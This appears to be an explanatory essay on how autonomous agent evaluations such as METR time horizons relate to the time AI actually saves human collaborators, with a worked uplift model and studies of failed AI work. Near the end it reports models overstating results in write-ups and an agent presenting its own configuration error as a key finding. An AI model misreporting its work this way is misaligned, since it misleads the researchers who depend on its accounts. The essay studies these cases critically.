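# What Makes AI Useful to a Human Collaborator, and Why Autonomous Tests Miss It

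## What autonomous tests measure and what assisted work requires

An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as running code or editing files, to finish a task. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Most well-known figures on agents' abilities come from autonomous evaluations. A tester sets a fixed task, nobody helps the agent while it works, and a scoring program or a judge grades the final output. The agent's success rate is the share of test tasks on which its output passes.

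People who use agents in their jobs mostly do assisted work instead, in which they use AI and stay responsible for the result. They care about uplift, the gain from having AI, measured here as the time a job takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a job takes four hours alone and two with an agent, the uplift is 2. An uplift below 1 means the AI slowed the person down.

Success rates are much easier to collect than uplift figures, which makes them a tempting substitute. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents wrongly treats the difficulty of the tests an agent passes as a proxy for its practical value. How good the proxy is depends on how much autonomous and assisted work overlap.

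### One task in two settings

Reproducing a figure from someone else's paper is a common chore in machine learning research. Suppose the figure shows error falling as training data grows, with one curve for a standard method and one for a new method.

Someone has to prepare this task before it can be used as an autonomous evaluation. The best-known tests of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical METR task as having written instructions, starter resources such as code and data, and a scoring function. For the figure, the instructions would specify which curves to produce and in what file format, and the starter resources would include the paper and the dataset. The agent reads the paper, writes training code, hits an error when loading the data, fixes it, trains the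 models, compares its curves with the published ones and decides that it is done. The scoring program then checks whether every point lies within, say, 5% of the published value. If one point out of ten falls outside that range, the run fails. Kwa and colleagues converted graded scores to pass or fail in a similar way, and on the hardest tasks an agent's partial progress usually counted as zero. They ran each agent about eight times on each task, since an agent that passes once may fail on the next attempt.

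The task writer did much of the thinking before the agent started, by choosing the figure, deciding what would count as success and making sure that the instructions were sufficient. METR had a person complete every task at least once to confirm that they were. Kwa and colleagues say that their tasks need much less context than an average task in the middle of a larger project. By context they mean what an experienced employee knows and the task description leaves out.

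A researcher might give an agent the same job in a single line, asking it to check whether the data-efficiency result holds up on the lab's own setup, without specifying a figure, format or tolerance. The researcher wants to know whether the new method is worth building on. A rough plot of the three smallest data sizes, ready in twenty minutes, might settle that better than a faithful reproduction the next day.

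When the first plot arrives, the researcher immediately sees that the agent measured error on the wrong split of the data, and tells it to fix that and leave everything else alone. Later the agent finds that the paper doesn't explain how its dataset was filtered. An agent working alone would have to guess, but here the researcher can write to one of the authors and get an answer within hours, provided that the agent raises the problem instead of hiding a guess in the code. No program scores the final result, so the researcher has to spend time looking at the plot, reading some of the code and deciding whether to believe it.

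### How METR computes a time horizon

A success rate alone is not very informative, because anyone can raise it by choosing easier tasks. To account for difficulty, METR measures how long each task takes people. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

The measurement starts with human attempts. For the original 2025 study, professionals with about five years of experience on average worked through most of the tasks. On the longer software tasks, they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. METR used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The 170 tasks ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of file names, which takes a few seconds, to software projects of around 30 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected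 by one very slow person than an ordinary average is.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their passes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each agent, the fitting procedure finds h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is σ(0), which is one half. So h, the time horizon, is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

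The success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original study, fell gradually as tasks got longer. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed four times in five, was only about 15 minutes. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, these figures also imply a success rate of about one in five on tasks of nearly four hours. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that someone can give the model an hour's work and expect it to finish.

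The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method ignores the time the AI takes, which matters to a person waiting for an answer. They also refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

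A more awkward detail for assisted work is that METR timed skilled people who were new to the project. On a small set of real issues from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, an issue that takes a contractor ten hours might take a maintainer between half an hour and two hours. A maintainer who hands it to an agent can save at most that much time, however long the agent's time horizon is.

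### Where the measure stands in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months. A forty-hour week would be about forty times the 2025 figure, though on a different set of tasks.

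The full title of METR's update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because too few tasks are hard enough. To estimate a model's ability, METR needs both tasks that the model can solve and tasks that it can't, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The original suite consisted mostly of tasks that took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little to set an upper limit on its estimated ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

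Longer tasks are the obvious fix, and METR has added some, but someone has to time people doing them. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR often uses estimates instead of timing people. Nguyen and Fithian report that, in the suite METR used until this year's update, 29% of the 228 tasks had an expert's estimate in place of a usable human measurement. Cotra notes that long tasks are the most likely to rely on such estimates.

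In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. It seems reasonable to trust the estimated growth rate much more than the horizon lengths.

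More timing data would not help with work that has no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some tasks of this sort from METR's update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR does rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

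The original study had already found a milder version of the same gap. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a vague specification or an unclear success criterion. The average task had about three of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Each additional feature was associated with a drop of about 8% in the success rate. But agents had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. This counts against the idea that rising horizons reflect only practice on neat problems, although it leaves open what happens on tasks messier than any tested.

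### The abilities each setting rewards

An agent that works alone has to direct itself, recover from its own errors and judge when the work is finished. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 for OpenAI's later o1 model. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early, which often meant submitting an answer without looking at everything needed to reach it.

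A researcher working alongside the agent could have prevented many of these failures by saying "that command won't work, try another" or "you haven't run it yet." So autonomous scores depend partly on abilities that a person could supply, though that person would have to keep watching the agent.

In assisted work the agent needs to understand a loose request, respond quickly, take correction, explain what it did and hand the job back when it is stuck. Wang and colleagues cover many of these requirements under four headings: task alignment (a shared understanding of the job between person and agent), steerability (how well the agent responds to control while it works), verification (whether the person can tell if the output is right) and adaptability (improvement from one session to the next). An ordinary pass-or-fail test measures very little of this. Wang and colleagues observe that agents'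 code changes on a standard software test are consistently longer than the reference solutions, even where success rates are high. The extra length gives a human reviewer more to read but doesn't affect an automated score.

In a few cases, autonomous tests and assisted work reward opposite behavior. In an autonomous test, nobody can answer a question, so an agent that stops to ask one fails, and guessing is always the better choice. When a researcher is there to answer, a confident wrong guess can be the most damaging thing an agent does.

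Still, autonomous and assisted work require mostly the same skills. An agent that can't get a training loop to run is useless in either setting. One that fixes its own errors interrupts people less often, and recognising that a job is finished is closely related to recognising that it has stalled. Autonomous scores therefore probably give some indication of how useful an agent is to a collaborator.

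### Two questions for the evidence

Two questions about test scores can have different answers: whether a high score means that an agent helps people at all, and whether a higher score means that it helps them more. A researcher who only hands over half-hour tasks may gain a lot from an agent with a ten-hour horizon and little more from one with a hundred-hour horizon. Conversely, checking and correcting may take so much time that both agents slow the researcher down, the stronger one by less.

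Answering the first question requires comparing people working with AI to people working without it. METR did this in early 2025 and found that software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed AI tools, an uplift of about 0.84 (*June–August 2025 progress report*, 2025). On a small set of the same tasks, an agent working alone often wrote code that passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. METR calls the slowdown a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and models have changed greatly since.

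Even a well-run trial of that design cannot settle the second question, which requires comparing people doing similar work with weaker and stronger models. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that improving agents' ability to work alone now brings diminishing practical returns, and that the next real improvements will come from how agents work with people. They say the opposite assumption, that more autonomy brings proportional practical gains, has gone largely unexamined.

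## A worked model of time saved

The model below shows how an agent with a higher success rate can save a person less time. In it, the person hands an agent a task, waits for the result, reviews it, and either accepts it or finishes the job by hand. The numbers are round figures chosen for illustration and don't come from any study.

### The formula

H is the time the person would need to do the task alone. C is the time the person spends specifying the task, waiting idle and reviewing the agent's output. The person spends this time whether or not the output is any good.

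With probability p the output is acceptable and the work is over. Otherwise the person spends time d diagnosing what went wrong, then does the rest by hand. A failed attempt can still be useful, for example if its data-loading code works but its analysis is wrong. The salvage value v is the share of H that a failed attempt saves, so finishing by hand takes (1 − v)H. The expected time with the agent, A, is then:

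A = C + (1 − p) · [(1 − v)H + d]

The uplift is H/A.

For a one-hour task, H = 60 minutes. If v = 0.6 and d = 5, each failure adds 24 minutes of finishing and 5 of diagnosis, or 29 minutes on top of the overhead.

A low-overhead agent is quick to brief and check, with C = 15, but succeeds only half the time, so A = 15 + 0.5 × 29 = 29.5 minutes and the uplift is about 2.0. A high-overhead agent succeeds 90% of the time, but it needs a long brief, runs slowly and returns sprawling output. Its C is 40, so A = 40 + 0.1 × 29 = 42.9 minutes and the uplift is about 1.4. The high-overhead agent would rank far higher on a leaderboard of success rates, but it saves only 17 minutes per task, compared with 30 for the low-overhead agent.

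AI can also slow the person down. If C stays at 40, p falls to 0.5, and failed attempts are worthless but obvious, so that v and d are both zero, then A = 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 minutes, ten more than working alone. When v and d are zero, the agent saves time only if p is greater than C/H, which here means succeeding more than two times in three.

An autonomous evaluation supplies only one of these quantities, p. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, explains that converting a horizon into a speedup would require measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, using something like screen recordings. Even p is approximate, because a scoring program and a colleague may accept different work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, warn that benchmark results don't necessarily correspond one-to-one to the quantities in a workflow model.

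### What the score alone would suggest

The table compares the fuller formula with a naive one based only on the success rate, still using H = 60, v = 0.6 and d = 5. The naive formula assumes that successes take no human time and failures save none, so an agent that passes half its tests removes half the work. This gives A = (1 − p)H and an uplift of 1/(1 − p).

| Success rate | Naive uplift | Uplift with C = 15 | Uplift with C = 40 |
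|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 1.63 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 4.00 | 2.70 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 10.00 | 3.35 | 1.40 |
| 100% | no limit | 4.00 | 1.50 |

At a 50% success rate, the naive figure is almost exactly right for the low-overhead agent, but only because two errors nearly cancel out. It leaves out 15 minutes of overhead, and it also leaves out the time saved by failed attempts. Each failure saves vH − d, or 31 minutes, which averages 15.5 minutes per task when half the tasks fail.

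The two readings agree when C = (1 − p)(vH − d), which gives a crossing point of

p = 1 − C/(vH − d)

With C = 15, this is 1 − 15/31, or about 0.52. Below the crossing point, the score understates uplift because most attempts fail but still save some time. Above it, the score overstates uplift because the overhead remains however often the agent succeeds.

If vH − d is no larger than C, the naive reading never understates uplift. The high-overhead agent meets this condition, because its failures save 31 minutes but take 40 minutes to obtain.

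In the top row, an agent that never succeeds still gives an uplift of 1.36 when C = 15, because the salvage value is generous. The person spends 15 minutes on overhead and 5 on diagnosis, and gets 36 minutes' worth of usable work. How much time failed attempts save has to be measured, and the crossing point is very sensitive to it. At v = 0.4 the crossing point drops from 0.52 to about 0.21, and at v = 0.3 it disappears.

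As agents improve, they move down the table. If overhead and salvage stayed the same, scores would therefore first understate an agent's usefulness and then overstate it by a growing amount.

### The ceiling

As p approaches 1, A approaches C and the uplift approaches its ceiling of H/C, which is 4 for the low-overhead agent and 1.5 for the high-overhead one. Someone using the high-overhead agent would gain much more from a shorter review than from the last 10% of reliability, which would save only 2.9 minutes.

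*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same ceiling and compares it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this law, the part of a job that can't be accelerated limits the speedup of the whole. If a quarter of the work stays at its old pace, the whole job can get at most four times faster.

OpenAI's researchers applied a formula of this kind to real timings in *GDPval* (2025), a test in which experts compare AI output with the work of experienced professionals. On 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and graders took 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times faster than a person, but experts preferred it to the human one only 39% of the time. The researchers assumed that a person would redo the rest from scratch. Once they counted the time for review and redoing, the speedup fell from 90 times to 1.12 times.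 For the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the figure was 0.87, meaning that using it took longer than doing the work without AI.

Redoing everything from scratch means setting v to zero, which is probably too pessimistic. When other experts looked at the GPT-5 work that had lost, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". Lijo recalculated the speedup for failures that required anything from no extra work to a full redo, and got a range of 1.12 to 3.56. With the salvage value of 0.6 used above and no diagnosis time, the speedup would be about 1.9. For the same agent on the same tasks, the assumed time needed to fix a failure can change the estimated speedup by a factor of about three.

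Newer models win more often. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* reports that GPT-5.2 tied or beat the professionals 72% of the time, and estimates that trying it first on a seven-hour task would save about three hours on average. The formula gives a similar answer with *GDPval*'s review time and no salvage. But review time limits the uplift regardless of the success rate. With 109 minutes of review for 404 minutes of work, even a flawless model that answered instantly could not give an uplift above 3.7. A higher uplift would require faster or fewer reviews.

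The ceiling also depends on who is doing the work. Maintainers are much faster on their own code than outside contractors, so a task that takes a contractor an hour might take a maintainer 12 minutes. If briefing and checking the agent takes the maintainer 15 minutes, the ceiling is 0.8 and the agent isn't worth using at any success rate. A maintainer would probably check faster than a contractor, but would have to check much faster for the agent to save a meaningful amount of time.

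Longer tasks increase H, but they raise the ceiling only if C grows more slowly. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that it often won't. Liang's model treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which the agent can't settle without knowing what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces, and this work grows in proportion to the size of the task. In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the task still doubled the effort.

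Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is mostly built into the assumptions. The proportionality weakens where a machine can do the checking, as with code that has thorough tests or a proof that a computer can verify. A person might then check ten hours of work about as quickly as one, and the ceiling would rise almost tenfold. Liang's assumption seems closer to the truth for a research plan or a product design, which someone has to read and think about.

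### The quantities don't move independently

So far only p has changed, which isn't very realistic. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Suppose the low-overhead agent's success rate rises from 50% to 75%, but each remaining failure takes up 58 minutes of the person's time instead of 29. The expected time lost to failure is 0.25 × 58 = 14.5 minutes, the same as before, so the person saves no additional time even though the agent scores higher.

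A change in p can also change C, because people check a reliable agent less. In Lijo's model, the ideal checking time falls by a fixed amount each time the error rate drops tenfold. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per task, and so does reducing it from 1% to 0.1%, as long as some checking is still worthwhile. This is in addition to the time saved by having fewer failures, so holding C fixed can understate the benefit of a more reliable agent.

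People also differ in how well they check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate and how hard to check. In this model, tiny differences in checking ability can lead to sharply different behavior. Some workers rationally delegate more than their employer would want, and the quality of their work drops even when the AI raises the basic success rate.

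The person can also prompt the agent again after a failure instead of taking over. If each attempt takes time C and has the same chance p of success, the expected total time is C/p. In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer Glyph (2025) considers a task that would take 45 minutes by hand, where each attempt with the agent takes about 11 minutes to write, run and check. At one success in four the person barely breaks even, and at one in five they lose time. Glyph suspects that people miss such losses because they remember the prompt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures before it.

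*GDPval*'s figures show the same split between strong and weak models. Retrying until something works raises GPT-5's speedup from 1.12 to 1.39 but lowers GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46. *GDPval* notes that this calculation understates the models' speedups, since in practice people improve their prompts between attempts and get faster at reviewing.

### What the formula leaves out

**Undetected errors.** The formula is valid only if review catches every failure. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI draft for a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes with the wrong figures still in it. The formula gives the careless analyst an uplift of 15 and the careful one 2.6, because it leaves out any later consequences of the errors.

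Adding to A the expected time spent repairing later damage corrects for this. If 3% of the low-overhead agent's tasks end in a missed error that takes ten hours to fix, that adds 18 minutes per task, and the uplift falls from 2.0 to about 1.3. Misplaced trust makes such misses more likely. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. The reviewer let no errors through when told the true error rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it mostly skipped checking, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. That was one AI model following costs written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence of how far people would be misled.

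Missed errors can also delay other work. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team as a queue, where waiting times depend on both the average length of tasks and how much it varies. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and each takes an hour by hand. Their formula gives an average wait of 30 minutes before anyone starts on a task. Now suppose AI cuts the work to a 15-minute review, but 3% of tasks come back needing 500 minutes of repairs. The average time per task halves to 30 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 45 minutes because other tasks are held up during the long repairs.

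**Parallel work.** Waiting counts towards C only if the person is idle. If 10 of the low-overhead agent's 15 minutes are waiting time and the person can fill them with other useful work, C drops to 5 and the uplift rises from 2.0 to about 3.1. In an update on its productivity trials, METR (2026) reports that some participants worked on something unrelated while the agent ran, which made it hard for them to record their time on a task.

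METR (2026) analyzed coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and estimated that their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have taken between about 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. The person with the highest figure averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. With so few people, the link between running more agents and saving more time is only a correlation, and METR regards the figures as a soft upper limit on real uplift.

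**Which tasks people take on.** The formula compares two ways of doing the same task, but people with AI choose different tasks. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends a day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), at an hour each. AI halves the time for each pull request but doesn't speed up the documents. The original work then takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer uses the two spare hours to write four more pull requests. The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, an uplift of 1.5.

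The gain in value is between the two if the engineer knows how much AI helps with each task and chooses tasks accordingly. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which gives a gain of about 1.41. The gap between the two uplifts widens as AI's help becomes more uneven across tasks. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3 on the new ones.

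METR's staff call work that someone does only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Epoch AI, a research group, had to account for such tasks when it studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken an engineer over 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the contributors would have built less or something different.

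**Learning.** Anthropic (2026) reports that more experienced users of Claude attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. Practice may raise p, but people who get good results are also more likely to keep using Claude, which could produce the same pattern.

However, people who use the agent may not learn the skills they need to work alone or to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomized experiments in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Anthropic reports that they scored 17% lower on a quiz about ideas they had used minutes earlier. Weaker debugging would make reviews slower or less reliable. It would also raise H, the time the person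 needs without AI. Since uplift is H/A, the agent could then appear more useful because the person had become less able to work without it.

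## The value of unfinished and failed AI work

Pass/fail scoring underrates some failed work and overrates some work that passes. An agent that builds a data pipeline correctly except for the last step scores zero, although a colleague could finish the job in ten minutes and save an afternoon. Another agent's code passes every test, but the team has to spend an hour rewriting it before anyone will accept it.

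The worked model's figure of 60% for the work saved by a failed attempt was an assumption. Better evidence comes from a handful of studies in which people judged how much of an agent's output they could use.

### Code that passes its tests

In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR graded the same AI-written code in two ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, worked alone on 18 issues, or requests for a change, from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR first ran tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions and that the agent never saw. It then reviewed a sample of the code by hand to judge whether it was mergeable, meaning that the project could adopt it without substantial extra work.

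The agent passed all the maintainers' tests on 38% of its attempts (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). METR reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none mergeable, including the four that had passed those tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one had a fault in its core logic that the maintainers' tests had missed.

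METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable. For the four attempts that had passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the eleven that had failed. If all of these tasks would have taken the average 78 minutes by hand, the passing code saved about two thirds of the work and the failing code saved nearly 40%, a much smaller difference than scores of 1 and 0 suggest.

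Four of the 15 reviewed attempts got full marks on the tests, which naively implies a saving of 21 minutes per task. The repair estimates suggest a saving of 36 minutes per task, before subtracting the time spent briefing the agent and reading its code. If that overhead were 15 minutes per task, the two figures would agree, as they nearly did for the low-overhead agent in the worked model.

However, these issues come from the same trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI, and saving 36 minutes on a 78-minute task seems to conflict with that slowdown. The developers in the trial used AI while they worked instead of repairing a finished attempt, so the results don't have to match. The repair estimates may also be too low. METR describes them as very rough, and made them by comparing the agent's code with the maintainer's finished solution, which someone doing the repair wouldn't have.

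Both projects are mature and have hundreds of contributors, so they set higher standards for documentation and testing than most software does. METR also used a basic scaffold and a model that is now almost two years old. So although the result is good evidence that tests can miss a lot of necessary work, it doesn't reliably show how much current agents leave undone. Many of the faults were also easy to point out. METR gives the example of telling the agent that it forgot the documentation, which takes a person a few seconds.

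### What feedback can rescue

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, tested what happens when an expert points out such faults. VentureBeat reported the results in late 2025. Three models attempted 322 real client jobs, in fields from web development to translation. *UpBench* (2025), Upwork's paper on the test, describes the jobs as simple and well defined. Each cost less than $500, and such jobs make up under 6% of the value of work on the platform. For each job, experienced freelancers wrote a list of criteria based on the client's description and scored the models' work against it. Experts then gave feedback, spending about 20 minutes per round on average, and the models revised their work.

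The table shows three of the results VentureBeat reports. The last column is the share of failed jobs that feedback turned into successes, assuming no successful job got worse.

| Model and field | Completed alone | Completed with feedback | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data science and analytics | 64% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-5, engineering and architecture | 30% | 50% | 29% |
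| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sales and marketing | 17% | 31% | 17% |

A pass/fail test would score all of these failures as zero. But four in five of the failed data science jobs could be fixed with a short review, while most of the failed marketing jobs could not. Since each row of the table has a different model, the table can't show how much of this difference comes from the field and how much from the model.

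Upwork sells the work of human experts, so it benefits from a finding that agents need them. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Rabinovich, told VentureBeat that working with an agent takes "orders of magnitude" less time than working alone. That seems too strong. Even with a single 20-minute round of feedback, a hundredfold speedup would require a job that takes more than 33 hours alone, which is unlikely for most work that costs under $500. A five-hour job with three such rounds would be five times faster, which would still be impressive.

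The completion rates also need careful interpretation. Comparing a first attempt with a revised one doesn't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of trying again. If the people who gave feedback had also written the rubrics, they could tell the agent exactly which criteria it had missed. The rubrics left out style and other subjective qualities, and Upwork warns that the rates don't show whether a client would have paid for the work.

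Some failures give an expert very little to work with. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested older agents on complete freelance projects, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5%. In 45.6% of the failed submissions, the work was below the standard a client would accept from a professional, though a freelancer might be able to improve something like a mediocre logo. In 35.7%, parts were incomplete or malformed, including videos that broke off early and empty folders, which give a freelancer nothing to improve.

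### Work judged by an employer's standard

Agents have improved greatly since those studies. Epoch AI now tests them on tasks from its own daily work and grades them by the standard it applies to its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met that standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

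An October round with slightly earlier models gives a clearer idea of what was usable. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

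In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while a human designer made a simple one.

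Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it, but that such output can be helpful once a person has found and fixed the mistakes. They don't report how long the fixing would take, so work that scored 65% could save a lot of time or none.

The choice of tasks also makes the models look somewhat worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If a tester removes each task once AI can do it, AI will always fall short on the remaining tasks, even as staff hand more of their work to it.

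### Code, experiments, drafts and conclusions

A research project produces several things that people can use separately. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on which of these things agents do well, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike what it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

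On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections, but their parts differed a lot in quality.

The engineering was the strongest part. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without human engineering help. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing directory, one agent found the cause and fixed it. The researchers intervened only to repair a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get trapped in errors they couldn't resolve. The code came with a script to reproduce every result, but it was spread over a sprawling set of folders. One agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files. Anyone reusing the code would need to check for such problems first.

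The agents ran their experiments competently but often chose them poorly. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents relied on small datasets, either hand-picked or synthetic, so a negative result didn't rule out much. Still, the original authors found a few results interesting. In earlier research, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers had sometimes made it behave badly in unrelated situations. The personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. A researcher could follow up on that result without using the rest of the paper.

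The drafts were much less useful. Both authors praised the agents' literature reviews, but the personas paper cited only 16 works, compared with 52 in the original, and its main text had no figures, while the original had 15. Both papers were over the page limit. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its prose "dense and heavily hedged" even after the agent had rewritten it for readability.

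The conclusions were the weakest part. After a few signals failed to detect changes in the data, the second agent argued that no signal of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". A researcher who believed the conclusion might drop a good line of work.

A researcher who had handed over either question would therefore have received a decent survey of the literature, working experiment code, some pilot results and a paper to discard. The first three might have saved days of work, or the researcher might have chosen different experiments and needed little of the code. Kirgis and colleagues didn't ask the authors to estimate the time saved, so we can't tell from the study how much the failed projects were worth.

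Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose as a possible bias. To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The model had many of the same problems, though it did find and use a real dataset in which the data had changed.

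Models' conclusions were similarly weak in other research tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. A partial improvement might be worth building on, but an overstated write-up makes it harder for a reader to tell that the improvement is only partial.

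### When a draft is worth less than nothing

A failed attempt has negative value when diagnosing it takes longer than its usable parts save. METR's estimates imply that using code that failed the tests saves about 30 minutes. A maintainer who spent 40 minutes diagnosing that code, in addition to repairing it, would have finished sooner by starting from scratch.

Nobody knows in advance how much time a draft will save, so it makes sense to limit the time spent finding out. If a draft has a one-in-four chance of saving two hours and is otherwise useless, it justifies at most 30 minutes of diagnosis. Messy output can easily take longer than that to diagnose. Nguyen, though an expert on the exact question, could not quickly separate what was important in the agent's paper from noise.

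Hidden errors can do more damage because the person doesn't know there is a problem to diagnose. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher could fix this by raising the limit and rerunning the experiment with nearly all of the same code, but one who doesn't notice the mistake may plan the next month's work around a false result.

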